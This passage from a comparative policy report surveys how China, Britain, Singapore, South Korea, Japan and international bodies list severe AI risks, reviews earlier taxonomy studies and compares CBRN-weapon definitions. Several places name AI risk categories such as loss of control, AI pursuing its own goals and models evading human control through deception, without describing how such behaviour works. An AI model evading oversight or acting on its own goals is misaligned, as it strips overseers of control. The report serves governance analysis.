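Wen says that the framework is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark", and that regulators may follow it when they supervise companies. This gives companies a practical reason to read it, but because it creates no legal duty, its entries on severe risks rate "guided" on the coverage scale.

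By contrast, the binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. A TC260 standard on basic security requirements explains how to prepare. It is formally a recommendation, but it matters because these providers need to get through the filing process.

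That standard has its own risk list, which is quite unlike the framework's. It has 31 entries in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical information. In the 2024 version, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. That tolerance may be reasonable for rude or biased answers but would be far too loose for working instructions for a nerve agent.

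Enforcement also focuses mainly on political content. SCSP finds that the most immediate constraint on a Chinese developer is usually the danger of breaking content rules, rather than a future capability threshold. It also describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which includes fabricated videos of senior leaders. TC260, another state body, published a list with different priorities the same month, starting with hallucination. SCSP judges that the people who work on frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

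China's other binding rules are narrow. In 2026 it banned virtual partners and family members for minors. It also requires labels on AI-generated content. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added language on AI but created no new obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a targeted rule for each technology or use and rely on older data and security laws for the rest.

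The framework's entries could become binding later. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulation much faster than the United States would, and they note that standards for labelling AI content took effect within months. But labelling is a form of content control, which was already China's priority, so the example is weak evidence that entries on weapons or loss of control will become binding as quickly. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment offers better evidence in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), where she says Beijing has shifted this year from regulating the content AI produces to regulating the actions it takes.

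### Britain tests models but has no AI statute

Britain has no general law on AI. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. In July 2024, the Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the country still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, but it has not become law.

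The nearest thing to a British list of severe risks is the research programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its agenda of 2025 has six risk areas:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, chiefly biology and chemistry
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including loss of control
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation

The agenda tells researchers what to study and places no duties on companies. It is also selective by design. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. (In Chinese, both names would use *anquan*.)

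Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. The committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the institute disagree about a model's safety. The committee identifies ten gaps in British policy, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Most of the other nine concern missing powers and duties, such as the power to halt a deployment, and a country could fill these gaps without adding any risks to its list.

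The committee recommends a mix of new laws, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. But a select committee can only make recommendations, and the government had not legislated when the committee's report came out on 18 November. For now, British coverage of severe AI risks reaches "guided" at most, unless the developer is subject to a law that covers the harm regardless of the technology.

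Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could seriously disrupt the country, rates each emergency by how likely it is and how much damage a reasonable worst case would do. AI does not have its own entry because the government treats it as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time and makes other risks worse. An attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design would come under the entry for biological attack. This is sensible for emergency planners, who need hospital beds and vaccines whatever the attacker used, but the register is of little use to a developer who wants to know which capabilities to test.

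### The International AI Safety Report's three classes

Britain also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarise evidence for policymakers but do not recommend particular policies. The report has no legal force, but governments use it as a common reference, so its risk categories matter when comparing national taxonomies.

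It has three classes. Risks from malicious use cover criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Risks from malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition had a longer systemic class, with entries on the environment, privacy, copyright and market concentration.

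TC260's three classes look nearly the same. Both schemes separate faults in the technology, harmful use, and effects on society, and so does the regrouping that NIST suggested for its twelve risks in 2024. The agreement is real but shallow, as a comparison of the entries shows:

| Origin of the risk | International AI Safety Report 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults in the technology | Unreliable systems; loss of control | Hallucination; poisoned data; unexpected model behaviour |
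| Use | Criminal content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Agents; embodied AI; cyberattacks |
| Effects on society | Labour market; human autonomy | Social structure; environment; ethics; AI escaping human control |

(The TC260 column gives examples, not the full list.)

The international report treats loss of control as a malfunction, while TC260 divides it between two classes. This affects what readers expect to be done about it, because an engineer may be able to repair a malfunction, whereas a change in society sounds more like a matter for governments.

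Two terms can mislead readers who compare taxonomies by wording alone. "Systemic risk" in EU law includes weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which all fall outside the international report's systemic class. "Human autonomy" in that report refers to people's ability to make their own decisions, for example when they depend on AI companions, not to an AI system's ability to work without human direction.

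### Singapore sorts safeguards

Singapore has no general AI statute either. Its main documents are Model AI Governance Frameworks, which its media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), develops with partners. The original framework, from 2019 and 2020, covered ordinary AI systems. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published one for generative AI in May 2024.

The generative-AI framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. These are measures to take, much like the White House Accord's layers of control. The framework gives advice on security and incident reporting, for example, but doesn't list the cyberattacks this advice would prevent. A 2023 discussion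 paper that IMDA helped to write is closer to a taxonomy because it names six risks, including hallucination, copyright, and a combined entry for disinformation, toxic content and cyber threats.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out in January and reached version 1.5 in May. It has four recommendations for organisations: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. For example, an organisation might limit the risks beforehand by giving an agent read-only access to a customer database, so that it cannot delete records by mistake.

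The January version describes five kinds of harmful outcome: mistaken actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a software vendor's breakdown of version 1.5, lists 18 risks and 94 controls, probably mostly because it divides the same material more finely. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, such as a bank that automates its customer service. It focuses less on the company that trains the model, which limits how well it can address catastrophic risks that start in training.

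TC260 and IMDA both wrote about agents in 2026, but for different readers. TC260 also has guidelines for model and algorithm developers, while IMDA's advice is more practical for a company that buys an agent and needs to decide what it may access.

Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software tools, in 2022. Companies use it to check a system against 11 principles, including transparency, safety, robustness and fairness. Like NIST's general framework, it sorts by properties, which are also hard to match to hazards. It does not set a pass mark, and a good result does not guarantee that a system is safe.

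*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda rather than a list of risks. It covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to control them once they are running. Its section headed "Loss-of-control risk assessment" identifies research that scientists should do. The document places no requirements on anyone who trains or sells a model. In a crosswalk, it can serve as evidence that Singapore's experts take a risk seriously, which supports a grade of "named". A higher grade would need guidance for developers.

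### South Korea has a duty but no list

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it has separate rules for uses and for very large models. "High-impact" AI covers uses such as health care, energy, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide it must manage risks, explain results where they can and keep people in charge. Providers of generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Systems used only for national defence or security are exempt.

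Article 32 contains the safety duties for large models. The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

A decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall below it, while one with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^26. The system must also use the most advanced technology of its time and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. These extra conditions make South Korea's rule narrower than the EU's, where compute alone creates a presumption.

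Article 32 does not list the risks a company must look for, whereas the EU's Code of Practice has four fixed risks and California's definition lists kinds of incident. If a developer tested its model thoroughly for privacy leaks and bias without checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen, the ministry could object that the assessment was inadequate, but it could not point to an entry for biological weapons in the article.

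This makes the law hard to grade, because the duty is binding but the text does not tie it to any particular risk. Grading every risk "binding" would imply that South Korea has listed risks it has not, while grading them "absent" would ignore a real obligation. It is better to record the general duty separately and grade each risk by the Korean documents that mention it.

Enforcement is light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For the large-model duties, a company risks the fine only if it ignores an order to correct a violation. The order might cost a large foreign developer more than the fine, since the ministry can tell a company to stop a violation. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027. Foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those with more than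 a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative.

### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, mainly encourages research and adoption. It created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. It mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of what can go wrong. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice, but the act contains no penalties.

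Japan's more detailed list is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in 2024 and have since updated. The guidelines set ten principles for developers, providers and business users, including safety, fairness, privacy and security, and give separate guidance to each group. An annex sorts risks into technical ones, such as attacks on a model or false output, and social ones, such as disinformation and environmental damage. The guidelines also include commitments for developers of the most advanced systems, such as testing for severe risks, taken from the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 initiative.

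Japan's own AI Safety Institute has written a guide to evaluating AI systems, first published in September 2024. It has ten perspectives:

1. Control of toxic output
2. Prevention of misinformation and manipulation
3. Fairness and inclusion
4. High-risk and unintended use
5. Privacy
6. Security
7. Explainability
8. Robustness
9. Data quality
10. Verifiability

Some of these perspectives are hazards, such as "high-risk and unintended use", which is broad enough to cover almost any misuse. Others are properties a system can have more or less of, such as "data quality". The example questions under each perspective are therefore more informative for a crosswalk than the headings.

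None of Japan's documents imposes an enforceable duty on companies, so no severe risk in them can score above "guided". The documents may still influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the ministries, and Japanese firms often follow official guidance without the threat of a fine.

### The British and Asian documents side by side

| Document | Date | Force | Addressee | Sorting principle |
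| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China: TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026; earlier editions 2024 and 2025 | Guidance; a benchmark for regulators | Developers, service providers and users | Origin of the risk: technology, use or effects on society |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI, with TC260's security standard | In force August 2023; standard first issued 2024 | Measures binding; standard formally a recommendation | Providers of public generative-AI services | Type of content or rights violation |
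| Britain: AISI research agenda | 2025 | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | AISI's researchers and partners | Area of misuse or model behaviour |
| Britain: National Risk Register | Updated periodically | None for developers | Emergency planners and the public | Type of emergency, rated by likelihood and impact |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition, February 2026 | None | Policymakers | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |
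| Singapore: framework for generative AI | May 2024 | Voluntary | Developers, deployers and policymakers | Nine areas of safeguards |
| Singapore: framework for agentic AI 1.5 | May 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Four areas of safeguards |
| Singapore: AI Verify | 2022 | Voluntary; no pass mark | Companies that test their systems | Properties of trustworthy AI |
| Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | None | Researchers and research funders | Research problem |
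| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force January 2026; no fines before January 2027 | Binding; fines up to 30 million won | AI companies; Article 32 covers systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | Use, plus a compute threshold |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Fully in force September 2025 | Law without penalties | Government, companies and research bodies | None; a few examples of harm |
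| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | 2024, since updated | Voluntary | Developers, providers and business users | Ten principles; technical and social risks |
| Japan: guide to evaluating AI safety | September 2024, since updated | Voluntary | Developers and providers | Ten perspectives, mixing hazards and properties |

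## What have earlier comparisons found, and how far can they be trusted?

Government agencies and researchers have compared AI risk lists, and some now use language models to do it. None of these comparisons was designed to find missing catastrophic risks, and any of them could miss one. They are still useful for showing how often governments mention a risk and how rarely they say what to do about it.

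### Official crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a web page of tables that match NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to other documents, including Singapore's AI Verify, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a South Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI, and several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST staff review each table before posting it, but the agency warns that a listing does not mean either document fully covers the other. The page includes no Chinese documents, and the EU AI Act appears only in a table from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

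The tables mostly compare how organisations should manage AI. In 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute supplied one table on terminology and another on concepts. The first Singapore table, from NIST (2023), has 19 rows, one for each broad activity in the general framework. It matches one activity, describing an AI system's effects on people and society, to parts of AI Verify on transparency, safety, fairness, human oversight and social well-being. That row would cover both an engineered pathogen and a biased hiring tool.

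A second Singapore table, from NIST (2025), is much finer. It takes more than 200 suggested actions from NIST's generative-AI volume and gives at least one matching AI Verify process for each. This is one complete row:

| NIST action | AI Verify process |
| --- | --- |
| GV-1.3-003 | Safety 4.4.1 |

A reader has to open both documents to find out what the codes refer to. NIST's action is to draw up a test plan before developing a highly capable model, and to check periodically for misuse of CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. In the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, process 4.4.1 is to assign a reviewer who knows how people will use the model and have that person review it after deployment. CBRN and cyber misuse come up only in the list of evidence for this process, as examples of what a company should assess before deployment.

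The two entries therefore overlap, but they differ on timing. A company that trained a dangerous model and first tested it a week before release could satisfy the Singaporean entry but not the American one. The table doesn't show this difference, or that the row relates to weapons. Seven other NIST actions point to process 4.4.1, including one on reconsidering how much risk an organisation will tolerate.

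If both documents omitted a hazard such as self-replication, this table would not show the gap, because its rows come from NIST's list of actions and every action has a match in AI Verify. The matching also runs only from NIST to AI Verify, so a reader cannot tell which parts of AI Verify have no counterpart in NIST's volume. For example, AI Verify's third principle, reproducibility, does not appear in the 2025 table.

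These weaknesses matter only when the tables are used for a purpose they were not meant to serve. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the 2025 mapping should make it easier for businesses to meet AI safety obligations in both countries. A list of matching codes is roughly what a compliance officer with a finished NIST checklist needs. The matches are evidence that the two governments recommend similar management processes, but not that either has a complete list of risks.

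### AIR 2024: one list from 24 policies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares hazards directly, using a single list of risks drawn from a line-by-line reading of eight government documents and 16 company policies. The government documents are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The company policies come from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and mostly set out what customers may not do with a model.

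The team built its taxonomy from the bottom up, starting with the specific wording of policies. For example, OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, and the policy for Google's Gemma models banned unlicensed practice in the same fields. The team recorded these as shared risks. It added accounting and government services as separate risks because only the Gemma policy mentioned them. It then grouped these risks as "advice in heavily regulated industries", and put that group with two others under "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational risks". The finished taxonomy has 4 categories at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and 314 at the fourth.

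The list of 314 risks is less varied than it looks. The team created 72 privacy risks by combining each type of violation with each type of sensitive data, and 60 discrimination risks in a similar way. Together these make up 42% of the list. A taxonomy can therefore have hundreds of entries but few on severe harm.

The team compared governments using the 45 third-level categories. It found 23 of them in the EU documents, counting risks mentioned in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's aims without binding anyone. Only seven of the 23 had mandatory requirements in the AI Act, so more than two-thirds of the EU's categories rank as "named" rather than "binding" on the coverage scale.

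China's documents also covered 23 categories. The US figure is less certain, because the paper gives 20 categories for Biden's order in a caption and 16 in the main text. A similar problem affects the paper's best-known comparison. It reports seven categories that the EU, the United States and China share, but lists ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries
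- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other criminal activities

Whichever number is right, neither weapons nor cyberattacks has its own entry among the shared categories. The shared category closest to a catastrophic risk is unsafe autonomous operation, which covers people putting a model in charge of a system with no human in the loop. None of the 16 second-level categories covers a model that resists its developer, even though Biden's order defined the models it regulated partly by whether they could evade human control through deception.

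The choice of documents explains some of this. The team excluded the policies in which developers describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, before deciding whether to release a model. It wanted company rules it could compare with legal prohibitions, and acceptable-use policies fit that purpose better. The choice is sensible for studying hate speech or fraud, but it leaves out the company documents most relevant to catastrophic risks.

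The company results still show that a high overall match can hide gaps in the categories where an error could do the most damage. More than 10 of the 13 sets of policies covered each of the main security categories, but only six explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation. DeepSeek and Baidu covered over 90% of the categories in China's Interim Measures for generative AI. The two categories they didn't both cover were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated industries, although the Chinese rules single out uses such as automated control systems and critical infrastructure. The two companies' terms instead made users bear the risks of using the service.

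The team did all of this by hand, and avoided language models so that none could invent an entry. But it reports no measure of how often two readers agreed on a match. Some of its findings are also out of date:

- **United States.** President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the US count describes a document with no legal force. California and South Korea have since put the order's compute threshold into law.
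- **EU.** The seven categories with mandatory requirements come from the Act's banned and high-risk uses. The Code of Practice, with its four specified systemic risks, came out a year later. A new count would be higher, and most of the increase would be in severe risks.
- **China.** TC260's first framework came out after the study. Its entries on weapons and on AI escaping human control would add to China's total, but only as guidance.

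### A language model as the reader

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policy documents that CSET maintains. Most of the researchers belong to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which has its own taxonomy of 24 risks.

According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. It then graded every document against every risk on a three-point scale. The lowest grade means the document doesn't mention the risk, the middle grade means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and the top grade means it clearly describes measures, usually in a paragraph or more. By April 2026 the project included more than 1,000 documents, and CSET reports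 that it had added categories such as legislative status and stage of the AI life cycle.

In the 2026 version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most documents covered these five risks:

1. security vulnerabilities in AI systems
2. governance failure
3. lack of capability or robustness
4. loss of privacy
5. lack of transparency

AI welfare and rights was the topic covered least often, followed by multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or passing on each other's errors.

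Governance failure's second-place ranking is probably wrong. The category covers rules and oversight that cannot keep up with AI, so a bill that creates a new AI office belongs in it only if the bill also discusses how such arrangements might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model does not apply the category accurately enough to support the ranking. It also found that the model generally gives too much credit to documents that contain governance-related language.

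If the model tends to overstate coverage, its high counts are more doubtful than its low ones. Overly generous grading would not easily explain the near-absence of multi-agent risks. The model could still miss a risk described in unusual words, and six documents are too few to show how often that happens. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says that a systematic validation study is under way and that researchers use spot checks in the meantime.

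The choice of documents is a bigger problem for comparing countries. Most of the archive is American, and much of that is federal. Members of Congress introduce many bills that mention AI, while TC260 publishes one framework a year. Simply counting documents would give a passing remark in ten bills ten times the weight of China's main list of AI risks. The results therefore describe what American officials and legislators write about, and the MIT researchers warn against treating them as globally representative.

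### Breadth and depth in US federal documents

The American focus is an advantage for questions about the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grades, but only for the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It also compares the results with a survey in which experts rated how vulnerable different sectors are.

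They measure breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, separately from depth, the share of those mentions that get the top grade. The category closest to the concerns of frontier-safety laws, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", appears in 123 of the 684 documents, so its breadth is 18%. Of those 123, 40 get the top grade for describing measures in detail, so its depth is 33%.

No risk had a depth above 50%. Federal documents usually give a risk only a few sentences, even when they mention it often. "AI pursuing its own goals", the category closest to loss of control, appears in only 38 documents, ten of which cover it in detail. Multi-agent risks appear in nine documents, one of which covers them in detail. No document mentions AI welfare.

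A top grade also means less than it seems to, because the collection includes proposals as well as enacted laws, and a bill that never passed can score as highly as a statute. Every document counts equally, whether it is a major executive order or one section of a bill. One entry is a section of a flood-forecasting act that describes a National Weather Service research fellowship and mentions AI as a possible research topic. The collection leaves out classified documents and any general law that applies to AI without naming it. It also ends before the June 2026 order on frontier models and the White House Accord, which probably matter more for severe risks than dozens of the bills it includes.

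The categories are too broad for some of the comparisons that matter most here. "Dangerous capabilities" combines weapons development, manipulation, cyber offence, AI development and self-proliferation (much the same as self-replication). A document only about chemical weapons would count towards the 123, so the figure cannot show whether any federal document discusses automated AI research. Self-proliferation also appears in the definition of "AI pursuing its own goals", but it isn't counted separately in either category.

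The figures for weapons are also uncertain because the study's appendix mismatches two categories, printing the definition of cyberattacks and weapons next to the name for fraud, and vice versa. If only the definitions are misplaced, 112 documents mention cyberattacks or weapons and 48 treat them in detail. If the names are misplaced, the figures are 160 and 62. Either way, about 40% of the documents that mention these risks treat them in detail, so the error has little effect on the general finding, but anyone quoting either count for weapons would need to check the underlying data first.

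The study also indicates how little the original six-document test could establish about rare risks. In a random draw of six documents from the 684, there would be about an 8% chance that any mentioned multi-agent risks and about a 29% chance that any mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers may have chosen six documents that covered more ground than a random draw would. Even so, close agreement with human reviewers on those six may not show that a model recognises the risks that matter most for catastrophe.

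### Why the same risk can rank high or low

Some studies average the grades instead of counting mentions. Hung and colleagues' data can show what difference this makes. The last column below scores each document 0 for no coverage, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for detailed treatment, and averages over all 684:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed treatment | Depth | Mean score (0 to 2) |
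| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% | 0.59 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% | 0.43 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% | 0.34 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% | 0.24 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% | 0.08 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% | 0.07 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 5% | 0.03 |
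| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.01 |

Security vulnerabilities rank first of the 24 risks by number of mentions but 17th by depth. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that tempt developers to release unsafe systems, has a higher mean score than lack of transparency, although far fewer documents discuss it in detail, because many brief mentions raise its average. Three risks have 38 mentions each, including toxic content, which 17 documents discuss in detail, and environmental harm, which only two do.

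Averages are particularly misleading about legal duties. Suppose a country has ten AI documents. One is a law that sets strict controls on biological weapons, and the other nine ignore the subject. All ten mention job losses in a sentence. On the scale above, biological weapons would have a mean score of 0.2 and job losses would have 1.0, even though developers would have legal duties only on biological weapons.

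In a close reading like AIR's, a government covers a risk if even one of its documents does. This is why AIR found discrimination covered in the EU, the United States and China, although it ranks only 12th by number of mentions in the federal data, with 87 documents. For catastrophic risks, the strongest document is usually the better guide, because one enforceable law can bind every large developer in a jurisdiction. The number of mentions is better evidence of how much attention officials pay to a subject, and perhaps of where they will legislate next.

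The results of close reading, though, depend heavily on the reader. One person might grade a vague reference to "public safety" as covering engineered pathogens, and another might not. When one person assigns all the grades, nobody can tell how many would change with a different reader. A second reader, or at least a published passage and reason for every grade, makes such choices visible. Language models can apply a rule to a thousand documents with less labor, but as the governance-failure category shows, a model can make the same mistake in all of them.

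Agreement among the comparisons is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The MIT and CSET mapping and the federal study use the same archive, taxonomy and grades, so they count as one piece of evidence. AIR is independent of them and supports two of their findings. The first is that documents name many more risks than they include measures to address. AIR found that the EU names 23 risk categories but sets duties for only seven, and the federal study found that documents covered every risk in little depth.

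The second is that computer security gets much more attention than AI systems acting on their own. This holds for both the company policies in AIR and the federal documents, but the categories only roughly match. AIR's security category largely covers people using AI to attack other systems, while MIT's covers weaknesses in the AI system itself. AIR's autonomy category covers people handing control to a model, while MIT's covers a model whose goals conflict with people's goals. The pattern is probably real, since it appears under both sets of definitions. But it doesn't show which governments cover loss of control or how strictly, because neither project compared the texts of all eight jurisdictions on that risk.

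## Do the lists agree on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons?

All eight jurisdictions have endorsed at least one document that connects AI with chemical or biological weapons. They disagree about which other weapons belong in the category, and about whether the danger lies in the knowledge a model contains, the tasks it can perform or the amount of help it provides. Only the EU, California and New York impose a specific legal duty related to the risk, and their rules do not cover small models built to design proteins or genomes.

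### What each jurisdiction's documents cover

The EU's AI Act mentions CBRN weapons only in its recitals, as an example of systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the working definition in its safety chapter, where the risk is enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious ..." and significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The first part is about people who could not otherwise make a weapon, and the second also covers people who already can, such as staff at a state weapons laboratory. Accidents include a well-meaning researcher releasing a pathogen after following a model's bad advice.

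The first of NIST's twelve generative-AI risks is "eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" relating to CBRN weapons or other dangerous agents. NIST's explanation is almost entirely about chemistry and biology, although CBRN also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Its draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, has an appendix on chemistry and biology but none on radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House Accord has the same focus, listing biosecurity and chemical threats.

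California's SB 53 covers a frontier model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, if the harm could reach the law's casualty or damage threshold. New York's legislature first wrote a looser test, requiring only that a model had materially enabled the creation or use of such a weapon, but the 2026 amendments removed the difference.

China's wording has changed between editions. The weapons entry in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covered the misuse of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is close to the first part of the EU's definition.

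The 2025 edition turned to the spread of knowledge, which that entry calls "loss of control." Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. According to Jiang, TC260 added that this could undermine existing weapons controls.

There is only indirect evidence that version 3.0 kept the entry. TC260 presents this 2026 edition as an update of the earlier classification, and one of the edition's new principles calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks. Neither that principle nor the entries on training data mention weapons; the entries cover problems such as false or biased content, unclear sources and poor labelling. The day after the release, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry how it assessed the risk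 of people using AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework but did not mention weapons, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026).

Other parts of the Chinese government have remained interested in these risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology. It also describes a November 2025 central-government white paper on arms control as apparently the first such document to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. None of this establishes the framework's current wording, so China's grade of "guided" is provisional and rests on the 2025 text. If TC260 dropped the entry in 2026, the grade would fall to "named".

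At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that severe risks could come from models able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or with the means of delivering them. Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and the United States signed the statement, but China did not.

When the British government renamed AISI in 2025, it gave the development of chemical and biological weapons as an example of a serious risk. AISI studies both, and has published recommended steps for developers who want to check whether their safeguards prevent misuse. This counts as "guided", though the steps cover misuse in general. Singapore's AI Verify includes CBRN misuse as an example of what a company should assess before deployment. This also counts as "guided", but barely, because AI Verify doesn't explain how to do the assessment.

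South Korea is graded "named" mainly because of the Seoul statement, since the country's AI Basic Act has a general safety duty but no list of risks. Japan is graded "guided" because its guidelines for business include the Hiroshima Process commitments, under which developers of advanced systems should examine CBRN risks, including ways that AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors".

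| Jurisdiction | Weapons named | Test | Threshold | What developers must or should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Uplift: lower barriers or greater impact | "Significantly"; each provider sets its own tiers | Must evaluate, mitigate and judge the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| US federal | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, other dangerous agents | Information or design capability | None | Should plan tests and check for misuse |
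| US states | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Expert-level assistance, leaving out public information | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Large developers must publish and follow a framework; all must report critical incidents |
| China | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | 2024: uplift for non-experts. 2025: access to knowledge and capabilities | None | Should keep sensitive data out of training |
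| United Kingdom | Chemical, biological | Capability, as AISI measures it | None in guidance | Should test safeguards; may give AISI access |
| Singapore | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | None stated | None | Should assess before deployment |
| South Korea | Chemical, biological | Meaningful assistance to non-state actors | None | General safety duty for the largest systems |
| Japan | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Lower barriers | None | Should identify, test and reduce the risk |

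The differences in the second column are smaller than they look. China's four categories are the usual grouping in its weapons proliferation policy, which includes missiles because they can deliver the other three. The Seoul statement also includes means of delivery. But signatories of the EU Code would have to test whether their models could help with a radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. A Chinese developer that followed TC260's entry word for word would not test for this.

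Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) narrows the category further. It proposes duties for frontier companies, and the four risks it covers include biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. There is a reasonable case for starting with biology, since nuclear weapons need materials that governments guard closely, whereas a pathogen can multiply once someone has made it. Still, a law built on this proposal would cover less than California's does now.

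### Information, capability or uplift?

The third column matters more because the same model can pass one test and fail another. An information test checks whether a model's answers contain something dangerous. A capability test measures how well the model performs, for instance whether it can solve laboratory problems as well as an expert. An uplift test needs a comparison group that doesn't use the model.

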